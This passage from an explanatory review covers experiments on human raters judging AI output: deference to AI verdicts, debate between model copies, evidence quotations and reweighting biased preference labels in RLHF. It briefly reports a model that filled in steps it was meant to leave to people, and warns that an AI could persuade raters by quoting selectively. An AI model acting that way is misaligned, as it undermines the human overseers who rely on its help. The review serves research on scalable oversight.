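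The researchers put the three suggested answers in random order and didn't show which one the model favoured, so that raters wouldn't simply follow the model. Even so, when the model's favourite was wrong and another suggestion was right, raters who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% on questions about values. In the other method, the model was supposed to leave the uncertain steps to people, but on one set of questions it filled in 96% of the steps itself.

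Help can also change how strict raters are. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers looked for mistakes in AI-generated video advertisements. On the same 60 advertisements, they marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they could see an AI system's findings and in 26% when they couldn't. They also took longer with the findings, a median of 4.1 minutes per advertisement instead of 2.9. The AI may have drawn their attention to real mistakes, since one reviewer's attention had faded without it, or it may have led them to accept false alarms, and the higher rate doesn't show which happened.

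It is less clear that fluency was to blame in any of these experiments, because none of them changed the wording of the help while keeping its content the same. A rater who follows a wrong verdict may be impressed by how well the AI writes, or may reasonably expect it to know more than she does. Adapting Hosking and colleagues' test of assertive answers to compare assertive and hesitant critics would separate these two explanations.

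### Debate between two models

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Both sides are equally fluent, so fluency alone shouldn't decide the outcome. The judge also gets the opposing case, which Kenyon and Beaulac doubted people would imagine unprompted.

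*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. About half began with a mistaken belief about the subject. In the basic version, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy took three short turns, and chose again.

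Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. When a single copy of Claude argued for one answer and people could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

Judging by the percentages, 92 people read the debate and 53 of them ended up with the right answer. That is not reliably better than chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 68%. Debate mostly corrected mistaken beliefs that had put people below chance at the start. The comparison with a single adviser also needs care, because someone always argues for the truth in a debate, whereas the adviser argued for the false statement about half the time. A persuasive adviser would therefore have helped some people and harmed others, leaving the average much the same.

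Combining judges' votes helped more. When the researchers gave more weight to the confident judges in a group, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Individual judges who felt at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, so a developer could keep those verdicts and send the others for further checks.

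Debate did not always help. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment, raters who saw two opposing arguments were no more accurate than raters without help, whether the assistant's verdict was right or wrong. They avoided the harm of seeing a single argument but also lost the benefit, and may have ignored both sides. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

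### Sources, time and expertise

The help that worked best at Google DeepMind contained no argument at all. Some raters saw only the assistant's search results and the passages it had quoted from them:

| | Assistant's verdict was right | Assistant's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters without help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Raters with search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

The first gain was statistically significant and the second was not, so evidence helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Raters who saw the search results without the selected quotations did no better than raters without help. They may not have read the results, just as many people in the health-chatbot experiment never clicked the optional verification button. Many raters skip the work of finding the relevant passage, and selecting it for them removes that work.

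Earlier studies found that smoother summaries made people rely more on wrong advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) did not find this effect for explanations that quoted the evidence and described how it supported the verdict. But the paper warns that an AI system could still persuade people by quoting selectively or out of context.

Jain and colleagues also divided the work, accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and using the majority verdict of human raters for the other 280 sentences. Across all 1,918 sentences, accuracy was 80.6% for people alone, 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the combination. Giving the raters evidence raised the combination's accuracy to 91.3%, a gain of about 38 correct verdicts.

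That last gain did not persist in a later round with the same pool of raters, whose individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and raters did worse when shown the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence than with no help. Their unaided improvement probably came from practice, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. Developers who test a tool on new raters could easily overestimate its value for experienced ones.

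More time does not guarantee better judgments. CriticGPT found bugs that experienced programmers had missed in 50 minutes. The lawyers took more than twice as long with rubrics as with comparisons but recovered less of the intended order. Running code has limits too, because a wrong program can pass the few tests a rater writes, as often happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

Expertise matters most when the rater needs background knowledge to spot an error, but it is expensive. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' 242 hours at about $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgment. At $1,000 an hour, the rate they used for lawyers at partner firms, one rubric score would cost about $79 and one comparison about $32.

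### Giving suspect choices less weight

Correcting ratings after people have made them costs much less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose doing this with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that includes a number called β:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

β stands for how reliably a rater chooses the answer with the higher reward. Developers normally use the same value for every choice. Suppose answer A has a reward 2 points higher than B's. The chance that a rater prefers A then depends on β as follows:

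| β | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 55% |
| 0 | 50% |

Under the formula, a small β makes the choice almost random whatever the rewards are. The choice is then weak evidence about which answer is better, so the reward model learns little from it.

Horter and colleagues set β separately for each choice. An AI judge estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and a second formula turns this into a weight:

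β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply β falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 5.5, a choice that is 90% likely to be biased gets a β of about 0.1, and one that is 10% likely gets about 0.9.

Only differences in β between choices help. Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. The next table shows the rewards that best fit these four choices.

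| β for the three biased choices | β for the correct choice | Answer with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Biased, by 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Biased, by 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Correct, by 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Biased, by 4.2 |

Lowering β for everyone increases the wrong answer's estimated lead, because the formula needs a larger gap in reward to explain why such unreliable raters chose the same answer three times out of four. Lowering it only for the biased choices puts the correct answer ahead. But if the judge flags the wrong choices as biased, as in the last row, the correct answer falls further behind than it would with no correction.

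The researchers tested this on questions designed to provoke well-known errors of reasoning, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four and trained models on these labels. A model trained with the same β for every choice, or a random one, gave the correct answer only about 1.7% of the time on the larger of two data sets. A model trained with the judge's weights did so 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a model that had not trained on these choices. Its score on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed.

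The method's success depended on how well the judge recognised each kind of bias. On the 21 kinds that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points. On the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the share rose by one point at most. For each kind of bias, the researchers also used 20 labelled examples to check whether the judge's scores pointed the right way, and reversed them if they didn't. This check relied on the data being sorted by kind of bias, which real preference data is not.

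No human raters took part, and the biases did not include a preference for confident tone, length or flattery. A judge that shares one of these preferences would tend to treat it as normal. AI judges may well share the preference for flattery, since those in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment favoured it much more than people did.

The correction also has to be the right size. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer the flat Everest reply and 40 prefer the hesitant one, which contains the same error, the rewards are equal only when each vote for the flat reply counts two-thirds as much as each vote for the hesitant one. If it counts half as much, the hesitant reply wins. The judge would have to estimate how far a bias has moved a judgment, a difficulty that Wilson and Brekke identified for people.

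An AI judge that corrected raters' choices would also have to guess each rater's reasons. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when an AI system decides that people did not mean what they chose. A rater who followed the HelpSteer3 rule for ties would pick the flat reply because it is shorter. A judge given only her choice couldn't tell her from someone who was swayed by the reply's tone.
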